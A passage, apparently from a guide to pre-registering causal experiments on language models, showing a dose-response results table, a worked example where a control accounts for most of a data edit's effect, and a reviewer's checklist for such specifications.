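| 0.92 | 0.69 (0.60 to 0.78) | – |
| 0.47 | 0.48 (0.40 to 0.56) | 0.58 |
| 0.32 | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.39) | 0.45 |
| 0.11 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.00 | – |
| 0.47, mixed | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.91) | – |

The real edit's effect falls within all three bands, so without a control this would look like the first result. But the control lowers accuracy by 0.38, 0.51 and 0.66, nearly 80% of the real effect at each dose, so the verdict is "no support". The agreement items could not have revealed the problem, because a model that always favours "a" gets them right.

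The model may be responding to how common "a" is. The mixed dose, which doesn't count towards this verdict, fits that idea, since it adds only about 97,000 "a"s and barely lowers accuracy. The researchers are not allowed to subtract the control's effect and claim the remaining fifth as confirmation, but they can register a test of the new idea. They would repeat the real edit and also change enough instances of "a dog" to "the dog" to keep the total number of "a"s constant. If accuracy then stays high, the frequency of "a" was the cause. If it falls as before, contradicting examples can lower accuracy even when the frequency of "a" doesn't change.

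### A reviewer's checklist

| What to check | Send the specification back if |
|---|---|
| Claim | It names an effect but not the cause under test, or no conditions where it makes no prediction |
| Intervention | A stranger could not reproduce the change exactly |
| Outcome measure | There is more than one primary measure, or the unmodified large model already fails it |
| Dose | The unit means something different in the large model |
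| Choice of doses | Rival accounts agree at every dose |
| Forecast | A dose has no number or band, or a deciding band also accepts the main rival's forecast |
| Plain extrapolation | It is missing, or it matches the explanation's forecast everywhere |
| Reach | The large model lies far beyond the sizes behind the forecast, with no intermediate sizes |
| Control | It contains the suspected cause, or its own effect has no limit |
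| Side effects | The budget applies only to averages, or it includes effects that the explanation predicts |
| Seeds | A result exactly on the forecast would still be inconclusive |
| Validity checks | The researchers could decide after the run whether a check had failed |
| Verdicts | Some possible result has no verdict, or has two |
| Next steps | A failure would not change what the researchers say about large models |
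| Date | Nobody outside the team can confirm that the document came before the results |
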